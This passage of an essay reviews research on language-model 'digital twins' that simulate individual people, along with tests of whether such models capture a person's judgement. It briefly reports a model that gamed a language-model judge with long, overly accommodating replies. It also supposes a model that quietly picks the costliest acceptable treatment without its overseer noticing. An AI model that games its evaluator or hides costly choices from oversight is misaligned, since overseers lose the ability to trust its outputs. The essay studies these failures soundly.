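| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Someone who gave the most common answer for everybody would reach 75% of the "ceiling" without learning anything about anyone. A better question is how far a twin gets from there to the retest figure:

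(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

The best twins covered about two thirds of the distance, and twins that had only the interview covered half. This is still a good result, since twins that had only a participant's age, sex, race, politics and similar facts covered about a twentieth.

A model's accuracy can also exceed the retest figure. Suppose the rheumatologist answers "yes" to some question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. The ratio can therefore be above 1 without the model understanding her better than she does.

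### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on topics including hiring algorithms, the sharing of misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. The researchers preregistered their plans. Much of the material was new, which matters because a language model's training data may include descriptions of famous experiments.

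Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and had about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers in its prompt. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between the two answers:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A correlation calculated for each outcome shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

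| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about a person improved accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing, and the 0.002 improvement over demographics could easily be chance. The full record did more for the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. If answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 means that when two people are picked at random, their twins put them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (The correlation isn't zero without personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

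### Accurate answers that don't tell people apart

Twins' predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate, because accuracy measures how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while correlation measures whether people with higher answers also get higher predictions. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic information might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so both pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

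Something close to this happened with one of the real outcomes, where the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Accuracy was already high without the full record because most people's answers were fairly close together.

Correlations can also mislead, depending on how they are calculated. Park and colleagues' early version reported a much higher correlation than the mega-study, but calculated it across questions for each person. Suppose people's average answers to three questions are 2, 4 and 6. The rheumatologist answers 3, 4 and 7, and the charity director answers 1, 4 and 5. A model that answers 2, 4 and 6 for everyone gives both women the same answer to every question. It still has a correlation of 0.96 with each woman's answers, because it correctly predicts which questions get higher answers.

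Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Someone who wants the rheumatologist's own view of a new treatment, rather than the usual one, needs a twin that does well across people.

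### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and found five.

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to the answers of the people they represented.
- They relied on stereotypes. Twins with the full record gave answers closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of the real people.
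- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- They leaned towards certain opinions. Compared with the people they represented, twins expressed more trust in others and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm.
- They were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to get it right whether or not the person did.

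The last of these appeared in other models too. When Zhang and Ma asked twins how many African countries there are, after mentioning a high or low number that pulls people's guesses towards it, three models correctly answered 54 more than 92% of the time. When asked whether to vaccinate if the vaccine itself carries a risk, about 45% of people typically refuse, but five models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Most models reproduced five to seven of the 16 effects found in the human sample. The newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so this distortion may shrink as models change.

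When a twin makes fewer mistakes than the person it models, the correct answers come from the language model's general training. If the rheumatologist's twin avoids an error that she makes, this is no evidence that she would have noticed the error after thinking for longer, or that she would accept the correction. The twin could therefore look like the idealised version of a person that Yudkowsky wanted from an extrapolation without being one.

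To test whether the language model or the personal records limited the twins' predictions, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees. They trained it separately on each outcome, using the same records together with other participants' answers to the new question. XGBoost needed data from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. This counts in the twins' favour, because they had seen no human answers to the new question. But XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 participants, so the records seem to be partly responsible for the limit. Although they were long, they contained little that was relevant to many of the new questions.

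### Twins against the average answer

If twins give answers close to the average, the average itself is an obvious baseline to compare them with. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) made this comparison in four datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study. It predicted each person's answer to a question using the average of the other participants' answers. This baseline beat the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the paper's reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the average reached 92.6% of the retest figure and the twins reached 89.0%.

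The average has an advantage here because it is based on other people's answers to the same question. A twin that comes close to the average could be very useful to a pollster when nobody has answered the question yet, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know about one person.

Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's, then measured how much of the remaining variation the twins could predict. They used the squared correlation, which would be 100% if the twins' departures from the average followed the people's perfectly. In the mega-study, the best version scored 4.4%. The score fell to almost zero when the researchers swapped twins between participants, so the little that the twins did predict was specific to the person.

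Part of the remainder is noise that no model could predict. Since Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much:

| Share of people's departures from the average | |
| --- | --- |
| Noise that changes between the two occasions | 38.8% |
| A stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others on most questions | 6.4% |
| Stable differences specific to the question | 54.8% |

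The second and third rows add up to 61.2%, a test-retest ceiling for the part of an answer that belongs to the individual. The Twin-2K-500 twins scored 5.3%, or about 9% of that ceiling. People have stable views that the twins miss, so the low correlations are not mainly due to people answering at random. Most of these views are specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of these question-specific differences, compared with about 10% for the twins.

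Predicting the average for everyone is least accurate for people far from the average, so those people are the most demanding test of a digital twin. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports such a test from November 2026, in which four models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and filled in a personality questionnaire for each. On openness to experience, GPT-4's typical error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that assumed everyone was open would have done well on most of them. When given no posts, two smaller models had an overall error of 0.47 on the same trait, lower than GPT-4's.

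The test used old models and compared them with a random draw, which is easier to beat than the population average, so it can't show how well today's models predict unusual people.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, suggest that models go wrong by giving answers that are too typical of the profile described. They took 14,000 respondents to a European survey, described each one to language models by attributes such as country and personal values, and asked the models 15 attitude questions. They also estimated the typical human answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with this typical answer, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the person described. People's own answers correlated less strongly than the models' with the typical answer for their profile, at 0.44.

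This resembles Hoffman's weighted sum, which applies the same weights to every case. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. In the two models' answers, it produced variation equal to 62% and 47% of the total variation in people's answers. People with the same profile answer differently for reasons the profile leaves out, such as a bad year or an argument with a brother. Asking the model again doesn't supply those reasons. Repeated runs produced only 12% as much variation as the profile leaves unexplained in people's answers.

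### Stronger models and richer records

Most of these results come from older models, but using newer ones didn't improve predictions in the mega-study. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins built on Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse.

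Selecting the right part of the record sometimes helps more than using a bigger model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* tests how well models predict whether a person would buy a product at a given price, using 30 people and 20 products held back from development. With the full survey transcript, a small model matched people's answers 57% and 56% of the time in two waves of the survey, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. People matched their own answers 85% of the time. Larger models with the same transcript brought no consistent improvement. But accuracy rose to about 62% and 63% when the researchers replaced the transcript with evidence from seven survey questions on restraint in spending and taste for distinctive brands, plus rules for when each one mattered.

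The latest version of Park and colleagues' study is the main counterevidence. It contradicts two of the mega-study's findings, at least for the General Social Survey. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the actual person on 73% of answers and with a model that had no personal information on 64%. For twins built only from demographics, these figures were 61% and 75%. The twins built from interviews and surveys also agreed more with the person than with a demographic stereotype. Their accuracy varied with education and income no more than people's own consistency did, and they showed almost no political lean. Their excessive rationality in the economic games didn't improve.

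Several differences could explain why these twins did so much better. Park and colleagues had interviews, and they used a stronger model than most of the mega-study's twins ran on. Their questions were also closer to the records. Twins with survey data had the participant's other answers to the same survey. Even after overlapping questions were removed, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. When the researchers discarded 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that interview length alone wasn't the main cause.

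Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins' predictions of question-specific differences accounted for 13.4% of people's departures from the average. On 29 other questions they accounted for 0.4%, although people's views on those questions were nearly as stable. Correlations in the mega-study were lower for political outcomes, so the gap isn't simply due to politics being easier to predict. More plausibly, a twin does well when the record contains something closely related to the question. Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the record lacked such information for the other questions or the model failed to use it.

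### How new the questions were

A twin can therefore be right about a question the person has never answered, and Park and colleagues' best twins often were. But they succeeded mostly on questions about attitudes, and the participants had just spent two hours talking about their lives and opinions. If the charity director's record included long discussions of risk and how much scale matters to her, a twin might predict well whether she would take the gamble on 1,000 people. The records used in the mega-study were broad, but they seldom covered topics so closely related to the new questions.

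Training a model on human answers doesn't yet solve the problem of predicting a particular person on new questions. Park and colleagues reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey by fine-tuning a smaller model, but they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions they tested. Ahn and colleagues changed the questions too. They took a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social-science experiments and tested it on 40 it hadn't been trained on. One version predicted 7.6% of people's departures from the average in the familiar experiments but only 0.7% in the new ones, less than the 1.8% predicted by an ordinary model without this fine-tuning. A second version did no better than the ordinary model on the new experiments. Centaur's success on new tasks gives some reason to hope that broader training will help, but it was scored on predicting a participant's next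 choice after seeing the earlier ones.

Even within one study, twins predicted poorly when the stakes were higher. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where participants could earn money, the typical error was 0.29 for the best-informed twins, 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.28 for a prediction of the average. Participants matching their own choices from two weeks earlier had an error of 0.21. Twins with surveys and interviews were also worse at ranking participants in the games than twins with only demographics. What people say in an interview may not show how they will trade generosity against money.

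The retests came two to four weeks after the first answers, so we can learn little from them about whether twins can keep up with a person who is changing. Zhang and Ma tested twins on a survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the date and the news of the time to the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, which stayed at about 77% for two of the models and 79% for a third. In all of these studies, participants gave the answers to be predicted within minutes of reading the questions. A twin of the rheumatologist could match every such answer she gives, and we still wouldn't know whether it could predict what she would conclude after a year of reading about end-of-life care and arguing with her colleagues.

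## How can one check that a person's judgement has survived the modelling?

A digital twin that matches 73% of someone's survey answers may have learned how that person weighs reasons, or only which opinions tend to go together. One can test this by changing one detail of a case, giving both versions to the person and the model, and comparing how much each one's answer changes. Suppose the rheumatologist is 80% likely to prescribe the stronger drug for a patient, but only 5% likely if the same patient has a serious infection, because the drug weakens the immune system. A model that predicts 80% and 75% is right about the original patient but has missed one of her main reasons for caution.

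Judgement has several parts, and a model can copy some of them while losing others. Each part needs its own test:

| Part of judgement | A test for a model of the rheumatologist |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity to relevant reasons | Make the patient's joints more swollen. The model should become more likely to prescribe the drug, by about as much as she does. |
| Indifference to irrelevant reasons | Change the patient's occupation, or list the two treatments in the other order. The verdict should stay the same. |
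| Weighing evidence | Raise both the pain and the risk of side effects. The model's verdict should change at about the same point as hers. |
| Recognising exceptions | Add a rare fact that overrides her usual rule, such as an operation next week. |
| Changing one's mind for good reasons | Present a good argument and a bad one that sounds just as confident. Only the good one should change the verdict. |
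| Knowing when to defer | Allow "I can't tell" and "ask a colleague" as answers. The model should give them for the same patients as she does. |

The rheumatologist may fail some of these tests herself. If she undertreats office workers because she sees them when she is tired, a model that ignores occupation will predict her decisions less accurately than one that uses it. Someone then has to ask her whether occupation should count, and judge the model by her answer instead of her past decisions.

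### Twins that met before their owners did

In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI twins on an everyday judgement, how much people like someone they have just met. They used 1,656 recorded video calls between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long. After a call, people rated how much they liked their partner from 1 to 7.

Ye and colleagues held out 355 of these calls, involving 710 different people, and built a twin of each person from that person's other calls. Each twin was a language model with a "persona card" in its prompt, which listed the person's age, sex, education and personality ratings and included three excerpts of what they had said. The twins of each pair then had their own first conversation and rated each other. Every pair met four times in each of four versions of the experiment, for 5,680 conversations in total.

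The average of the two twins' ratings correlated at 0.277 with the average of the two real ratings. When the same language model read the real call instead, the correlation was 0.321, so the simulated conversations contained most of what the model could learn from real ones. Neither figure is high, and a statistical formula based on questionnaires and people's past ratings of other partners reached 0.330. But the simulated conversations did contain some information that the formula lacked, since a correlation of 0.156 remained after the researchers removed everything the formula could predict.

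They then swapped or removed parts of the experiment to find out where this information came from. When the model read a different pair's simulated conversation, the correlation disappeared (−0.038). When it read the right conversation with someone else's persona card, or with no card, most of the correlation remained. A card alone gave a correlation of 0.218 but added almost nothing to the formula's predictions. So the new information was in the twins' conversations, though some of it must have come from the cards, because the cards shaped what the twins said.

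Simulated conversations don't always work this well. In a pilot study of negotiations, the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.523 with how much people liked each other afterwards when it read the real negotiation. The correlation was only 0.159 when it read the twins' version, because the simulation had already lost most of the information.

Ye and colleagues also tried to make the twins sound more like their owners. They trained the model further on people's own speech and adjusted its internal activity in a direction calculated for each person. In a test they had planned in advance, the two techniques together lowered the correlation from 0.231 to 0.154, a drop that could have been chance. In a later exploratory round with longer conversations, it fell from 0.277 to 0.094, a drop that is very unlikely to be chance. The altered twins were also worse at conversation. Someone repeated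 a whole sentence in 69% of their calls, compared with 6% of the ordinary twins' calls and none of the real ones. This is evidence against these two techniques, but a better way of imitating how someone talks might do no harm.

Predicting a pair's average rating is also easier than predicting each person's judgement. If Ann gives Ben a 7 and Ben gives Ann a 5, twins that predict 5 and 7 get the average right but reverse the two ratings. Ye and colleagues therefore checked whether the twins correctly predicted which person gave the higher rating, using the 223 pairs whose ratings differed. The twins were right in only 53–54% of pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. The owners' past ratings of other people gave the right answer in 56%.

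The twins also rated partners too low, averaging about 4.4 where people gave 6.0. Giving each twin its owner's average past rating mostly corrected this, but the twins then relied on it too heavily. When the researchers gave them someone else's average, the correlation between their ratings and their owners' fell from 0.284 to 0.005. Someone who usually likes people can still dislike a particular partner, and the twins weren't combining the average with evidence from the call.

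The last experiment added what Ye and colleagues call a learned appraisal head, a small statistical formula fitted to 574 other real calls. It produces a rating from the twin's answers to seven questions after the call (such as whether it felt liked) and the owner's questionnaire and past ratings. With the head, predictions from simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.378 with how much pairs actually liked each other. In the comparison planned in advance, including the twin's answers raised the correlation with individual ratings from 0.204 to 0.260, though the margin of error for this gain just included zero.

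But the head identified which person liked the other more in about 61% of pairs, with or without the twin's answers. It seems to have learned how generous each person is and how impressions generally turn into ratings, rather than what each person likes in other people. It had only one to three past ratings per person, which is too few to learn much more.

### Sounding like Dennett

A model can also sound like someone without sharing their judgement. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, such as whether humans have free will, and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer from the five and succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the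 researchers had expected about 80%. On some questions, the experts preferred one of the model's answers to Dennett's.

Passing such a test shows only that the model's answers resemble the person's writing closely enough to fool these readers on these questions. The person might still disagree with the answers, and some of them did misstate Dennett's views. The readers also couldn't ask follow-up questions. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* notes that this was not a Turing test, in which a questioner talks to a machine and a human and tries to tell them apart.

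The test was also fairly easy because Dennett had written about free will for decades, and a model could do well by restating positions from its training data. A question on which two of his published views conflict would better test whether the model weighs considerations as he did.

### When a formula beats the expert

Accuracy about the world can mislead in a similar way, because a formula fitted to an expert can outperform the expert, as most of the formulas in Goldberg's study did. Goldberg used two equations to explain when this happens, measuring accuracy by the correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses:

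clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnoses. Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's judgements, and G is how closely the two sums agree. C is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the clinician's judgements and what they leave unexplained in the diagnoses, so it measures any skill the clinician has beyond adding up scores.

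For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The clinician loses about 0.07 of this by departing from the weighted sum and regains about 0.05 because some of those departures are correct. So the formula removed some real skill along with the noise, but it was still more accurate than the clinician.

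*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes another study with this result. Psychology students predicted other students' grades, and a formula fitted to each judge's predictions was more accurate than that judge. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were correct for 74% of firms and the formulas for 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and reanalysed the data, most of the formulas were more accurate than their officers.

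A formula that outperforms an expert such as the rheumatologist may contain almost nothing of how she in particular weighs evidence. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, an earlier talk by Dawes, reviewed cases in which a formula with random weights did better than the judges, provided each weight had the right sign (so that a worse symptom never counted as an improvement). Random weights even did better than formulas fitted to the judges.

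Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the severity of each case. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their descriptions did. The doctors' skill was in noticing things, and a builder who gives a formula a ready-made list of features takes that skill for granted.

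### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of what such a list can leave out. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg will ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the data behind it, but people don't need that data to see that the professor will stay home.

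An ordinary held-out test barely shows whether a model misses rare exceptions. If one in 200 of the rheumatologist's patients has an unusual feature that decides the case, a model that gets all of these patients wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Testing whether the model recognises exceptions requires collecting them deliberately, for example by asking her when she last broke her own rules and why.

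In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation, one participant cared about how long patients had been waiting, but said that someone with a year to live "has to trump" a person in less need who had waited ten years. A weighted sum could reproduce this judgement only if need had enough weight to outweigh any wait, and it would then have that weight in every other case too.

Language models have an advantage here because they can process a mention of a broken leg in a doctor's notes even if no builder thought to include it. But they use general knowledge to identify it as relevant, so they may detect exceptions that the person would have missed.

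People also see exceptions where there are none. In several of the early studies that Meehl reviewed, clinicians had information that the formula lacked and still did no better. A fair test should therefore include striking facts that shouldn't change the verdict, such as a patient being famous.

### Equal accuracy, different reasoning

Models that compute decisions in different ways can predict a person's choices about equally well. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted ten standard kinds of model and two versions of their own to individual people's choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. In a study of 15 people, a simple weighted sum and their own model each predicted 90% of the choices withheld from fitting, and a neural network predicted 89%.

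Their model first edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the results. In the model of one participant, having any dependents mattered far more than how many there were, and extra years of life counted only for patients without dependents. A weighted sum can't represent either pattern, but it was almost as accurate for this participant (76%, compared with 78%).

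Nobody knows the true rule a real participant follows, so Cousins and colleagues also invented decision-makers whose rules they knew. One gave a patient a point for gaining more years of life, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, with some random noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds, but the weighted sum did not, though its accuracy was again only two percentage points lower.

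A well-chosen case can distinguish the two kinds of reasoning. For example, two patients might differ only in that one has one dependent and the other has three. Someone who considers only whether a patient has dependents will rate them equally, while a weighted sum will give the patient with three a higher score. One would learn more about the person's reasoning from a few pairs like this than from hundreds of ordinary ones.

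The same approach applies to reasons the person considers irrelevant. Most of Keswani and colleagues' participants ignored how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, and some dismissed small differences in features they did care about. One considered a two-year difference in waiting time too small to matter. A weighted sum counts every small difference, so several together can outweigh the one large difference on which the person would have based the choice.

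Cousins and colleagues also require that the order of the patients make no difference. If H(A, B) is the chance of choosing patient A when A comes first, then:

H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A)

They say rules like this partly set a standard for good decisions and partly describe real ones. If a participant tends to pick whoever comes first, a model with this rule will predict that participant's choices less well but may represent their judgement better.

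### Changing one's mind

A model that can predict what someone thinks now may not be able to predict how new circumstances would change their opinion. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested both in *HugAgent*. They collected interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). They also asked how each person's opinion would change in new circumstances, for example if cameras kept footage for only two days and officials checked it only after a problem. Language models had to predict both the current and the revised opinions from the interviews.

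| | Current views | Revised views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same person two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best language model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |

For current views, the best models closed 62% of the gap between the score from always guessing the most common answer and the retest figure. For revised views, where a near miss counted as correct, they closed only 38%. Only 13 people supplied the retest figures.

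The models' main mistake was to predict that people would keep their opinions. On the healthcare questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion had changed only 49% of the time. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. Longer interviews made almost no difference to predictions of revised views, and in two of the three subjects they made a model more confident in its wrong answers.

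Like Ye and colleagues, Li and colleagues swapped the information that the models received. Given the right person's interview on the right subject, GPT-4o predicted 63% of revised views. This fell to 45% when the interview was with the same person on another subject, and to 39% when it was with another person on the same subject. With only demographic facts, it scored 40%. GPT-4o was clearly using what each person had said, but apparently by finding statements related to the question rather than by learning how that person reasons. (People may also reason differently about cameras and hospitals, so some of the fall between subjects might not be the model's fault.)

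These tests measure whether a model predicts a change of mind, but not whether the person had a good reason for it. To find out whether the rheumatologist responds to good arguments or only to senior colleagues, someone could show her and the model a good argument under a junior colleague's name and a weak one under a senior colleague's. If she accepts the good argument but the model predicts that she will accept the weak one, the model has wrongly learned from her record that she defers to seniority.

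A considered change of judgement can be hard to tell from a passing one. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then realised while comparing two patients that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life, which looks like learning. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that models fitted to the same person's kidney allocation decisions in different sessions made significantly different predictions. Some of those differences may reflect learning and others wavering. Asking people later whether they stand by the new answer, and why, would help to separate the two, but most datasets contain only the choices.

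### Knowing when not to decide

Most models of choice have no way to represent a person who declines to choose. If a model gives each of two patients a 50% chance of receiving the kidney, the person might think them equally deserving, feel torn between strong reasons on both sides, or want to know more. A person who wants to know more would not be happy to toss a coin, as an indifferent person would. Four of Keswani and colleagues' participants said they needed more information to make a firm judgement.

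*Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies when people decline to choose between two patients who differ in age, drinking and number of young dependents. A model fitted to forced choices has no data on when a person would decline. It may predict the rheumatologist's prescriptions accurately and still give a confident answer about a patient she would have sent to a heart specialist.

A model can also flag a case for human help because it has too little data, as some of the imitation learners described earlier do. This safeguard is useful, but it is triggered by gaps in the model's data rather than by what the rheumatologist would find difficult. She may have treated hundreds of patients with heart problems and referred every one of them, in which case a good model of her judgement would refer the next one with high confidence.

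### Training on reasons

Builders can try to train a model on a person's reasons instead of testing for them afterwards. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *HUMANLM* that a model trained to copy someone's comments may learn to use the right emojis but get the person's stance wrong. They trained a model to work out a person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating before writing a reply. Another language model scored these guesses against what the person actually wrote.

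On six collections of real comments, reviews, emails and chats, this model beat the best alternative for each by an average of 16%, but the scores were still low, averaging about 13 out of 100. Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a post and compare their reply with simulated ones. About 56% rated this model's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs, compared with 45% for the best alternative.

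Scores from another language model can be misleading. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations and rewarded it when a language-model judge rated its line similar in meaning to the real one. The judge's scores rose steadily, but the model gave the real lines lower and lower probabilities. It had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies, and in a blind comparison with the real lines, human raters never preferred them. Letting the model reason before it replied made the problem worse. Training it to give the real lines a high probability worked much better, and with that goal reasoning helped.

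Wu and colleagues partly guarded against this by using a different judge for the final test and by asking real people. They also modelled particular users, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' dialogues had no identified speakers. But a language model inferred the "beliefs" and "values" in Wu and colleagues' training from what people wrote. Someone who calls a policy cruel in a comment could care about its victims or dislike the government, and a judge given only the comment will accept either explanation.

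### Are stated reasons the real ones?

Many of these tests compare a model with what people say about their own thinking, which people often get wrong. The rheumatologists in an earlier study described their policies poorly, and most of Keswani and colleagues' participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight but could not say what their weights were. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Li and colleagues accept that people may simplify or rationalise their reasoning when they explain it, so a model that reproduces someone's explanations perfectly might have learned only how that person justifies decisions.

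This is a good objection to scoring a model by how well its explanations match the person's. It is weaker against tests that change one detail of a case, because these compare only verdicts. A stated reason can still suggest which detail to change. If a participant says that one dependent counts as much as three, a researcher can offer two patients who differ only in whether they have one dependent or three, and see whether the participant is indifferent. Keswani and colleagues found that the reasons people gave while deciding revealed more than their later descriptions of their strategy, so those reasons are probably the best ones to test.

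When a person's stated reason conflicts with their record, the stated reason is sometimes the better guide to their judgement. Suppose the rheumatologist says that occupation makes no difference, but her record shows that she undertreats office workers. Someone could show her two files one morning that are identical except that one patient is an office worker and the other is a farmer. If she treats them alike, her statement describes how she judges when she is rested and paying attention, and a model that treats the two patients differently has copied the mistakes she makes when tired.

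## How far can testing go?

Showing the rheumatologist two nearly identical files is a good test because she is available to read them. Many proposed uses of a model involve questions that can't be tested this way. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI alignment, sorts uses of a model by whether somebody can check the outputs that matter. In the best case, anyone who doubts an output can check it by asking the person the same question. In a worse case, nobody can check the outputs that matter, but somebody can check similar ones. In the worst case, nobody can check even similar outputs.

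A model of one person can run into all of these. The rheumatologist can say tomorrow which drug she would give a new patient, so the model's prediction can be checked then. Having her reflect on end-of-life care for ten weeks would take too much of her time, but a builder could test the model on two weeks of reflection and hope that its ten-week predictions are as accurate. If someone wants to learn her values from the model, checking its predictions of what she will say or do doesn't settle whether it has those values right.

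### Questions the person can answer

Suppose a builder has ten candidate models of the rheumatologist and knows that one is right, but not which. The builder runs all ten on each new patient's file. If they agree, their answer must be correct, because the right model is among them. If they disagree, the builder asks the rheumatologist and discards every model that got the answer wrong. Each question removes at least one model, so the builder never needs more than nine questions, however many patients there are. This is a simple form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask about.

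It also works with far more candidates. Suppose the builder always follows the majority of the remaining candidates and then finds out whether that majority was right. Every mistake removes at least half of them, so a builder who starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes.

In practice, the rheumatologist may answer the same question differently on different days, and the candidates may all be at least slightly wrong. Taylor therefore claims only that if one of the ten is good, the builder can get predictions about as good as that model's, but will need to ask some extra questions.

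The assurance comes from being able to test any case, even though the builder tests only a few. The models M and M′, for example, give identical predictions until some unprecedented event E. When E happens, their predictions differ, and the builder can ask the person before acting on either one. The imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain relies on the same idea.

This only works if the check covers everything about the output that matters. Suppose a model picks one treatment from several that the rheumatologist finds acceptable, and tends to pick the most expensive. If the builder only asks her whether each treatment is acceptable, she will say yes every time, and the builder won't discover the extra cost to the hospital.

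### Questions that only resemble them

Suppose the ten models agree about everything the rheumatologist would conclude within two weeks, but disagree about what she would conclude after ten weeks. The builder can see the disagreement but has no answer from her to settle it, so active learning can't remove the wrong models. The disagreement is still a useful warning. It would be worse if all ten models agreed about the tenth week because they shared the same mistake.

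The hope is that a model that predicts two weeks of reflection well does so for reasons that still apply later. Taylor doesn't consider this hopeless, but shares Christiano's doubts about relying on a model in an area where nobody can tell whether it is working. How serious this problem is depends partly on money. Somebody could pay a few people to reflect for ten weeks and compare the results with the predictions, but no amount of money would make the same test possible for a thousand years of reflection.

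People are also poor judges of which tasks are alike for a model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models used as stand-ins for human participants, describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but can't reliably recognise examples of it. A person who could define the concept would easily recognise examples, so observers expect the same of the model.

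Another version of the Columbia mega-study paper, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), tested this kind of expectation. Respondents read about five of the experiments, saw the average answer in the control condition and predicted the average in the treatment condition, for humans and for their digital twins. Their predictions were consistently better for the humans. In three of the five experiments, the twins' actual average fell outside the margin of error around the respondents' prediction. So when a twin passes one test, our sense of what else it should get right is a weak guide.

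### When there is no question to ask

Taylor's example of the worst case is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Its builders have to find the concept of a paperclip in what it has learned. They can check whether a candidate concept predicts what photographs of paperclips look like. But the AI might use the concept to plan factories based on technology that doesn't exist yet, and a match with the photographs is little evidence that those factories would make paperclips.

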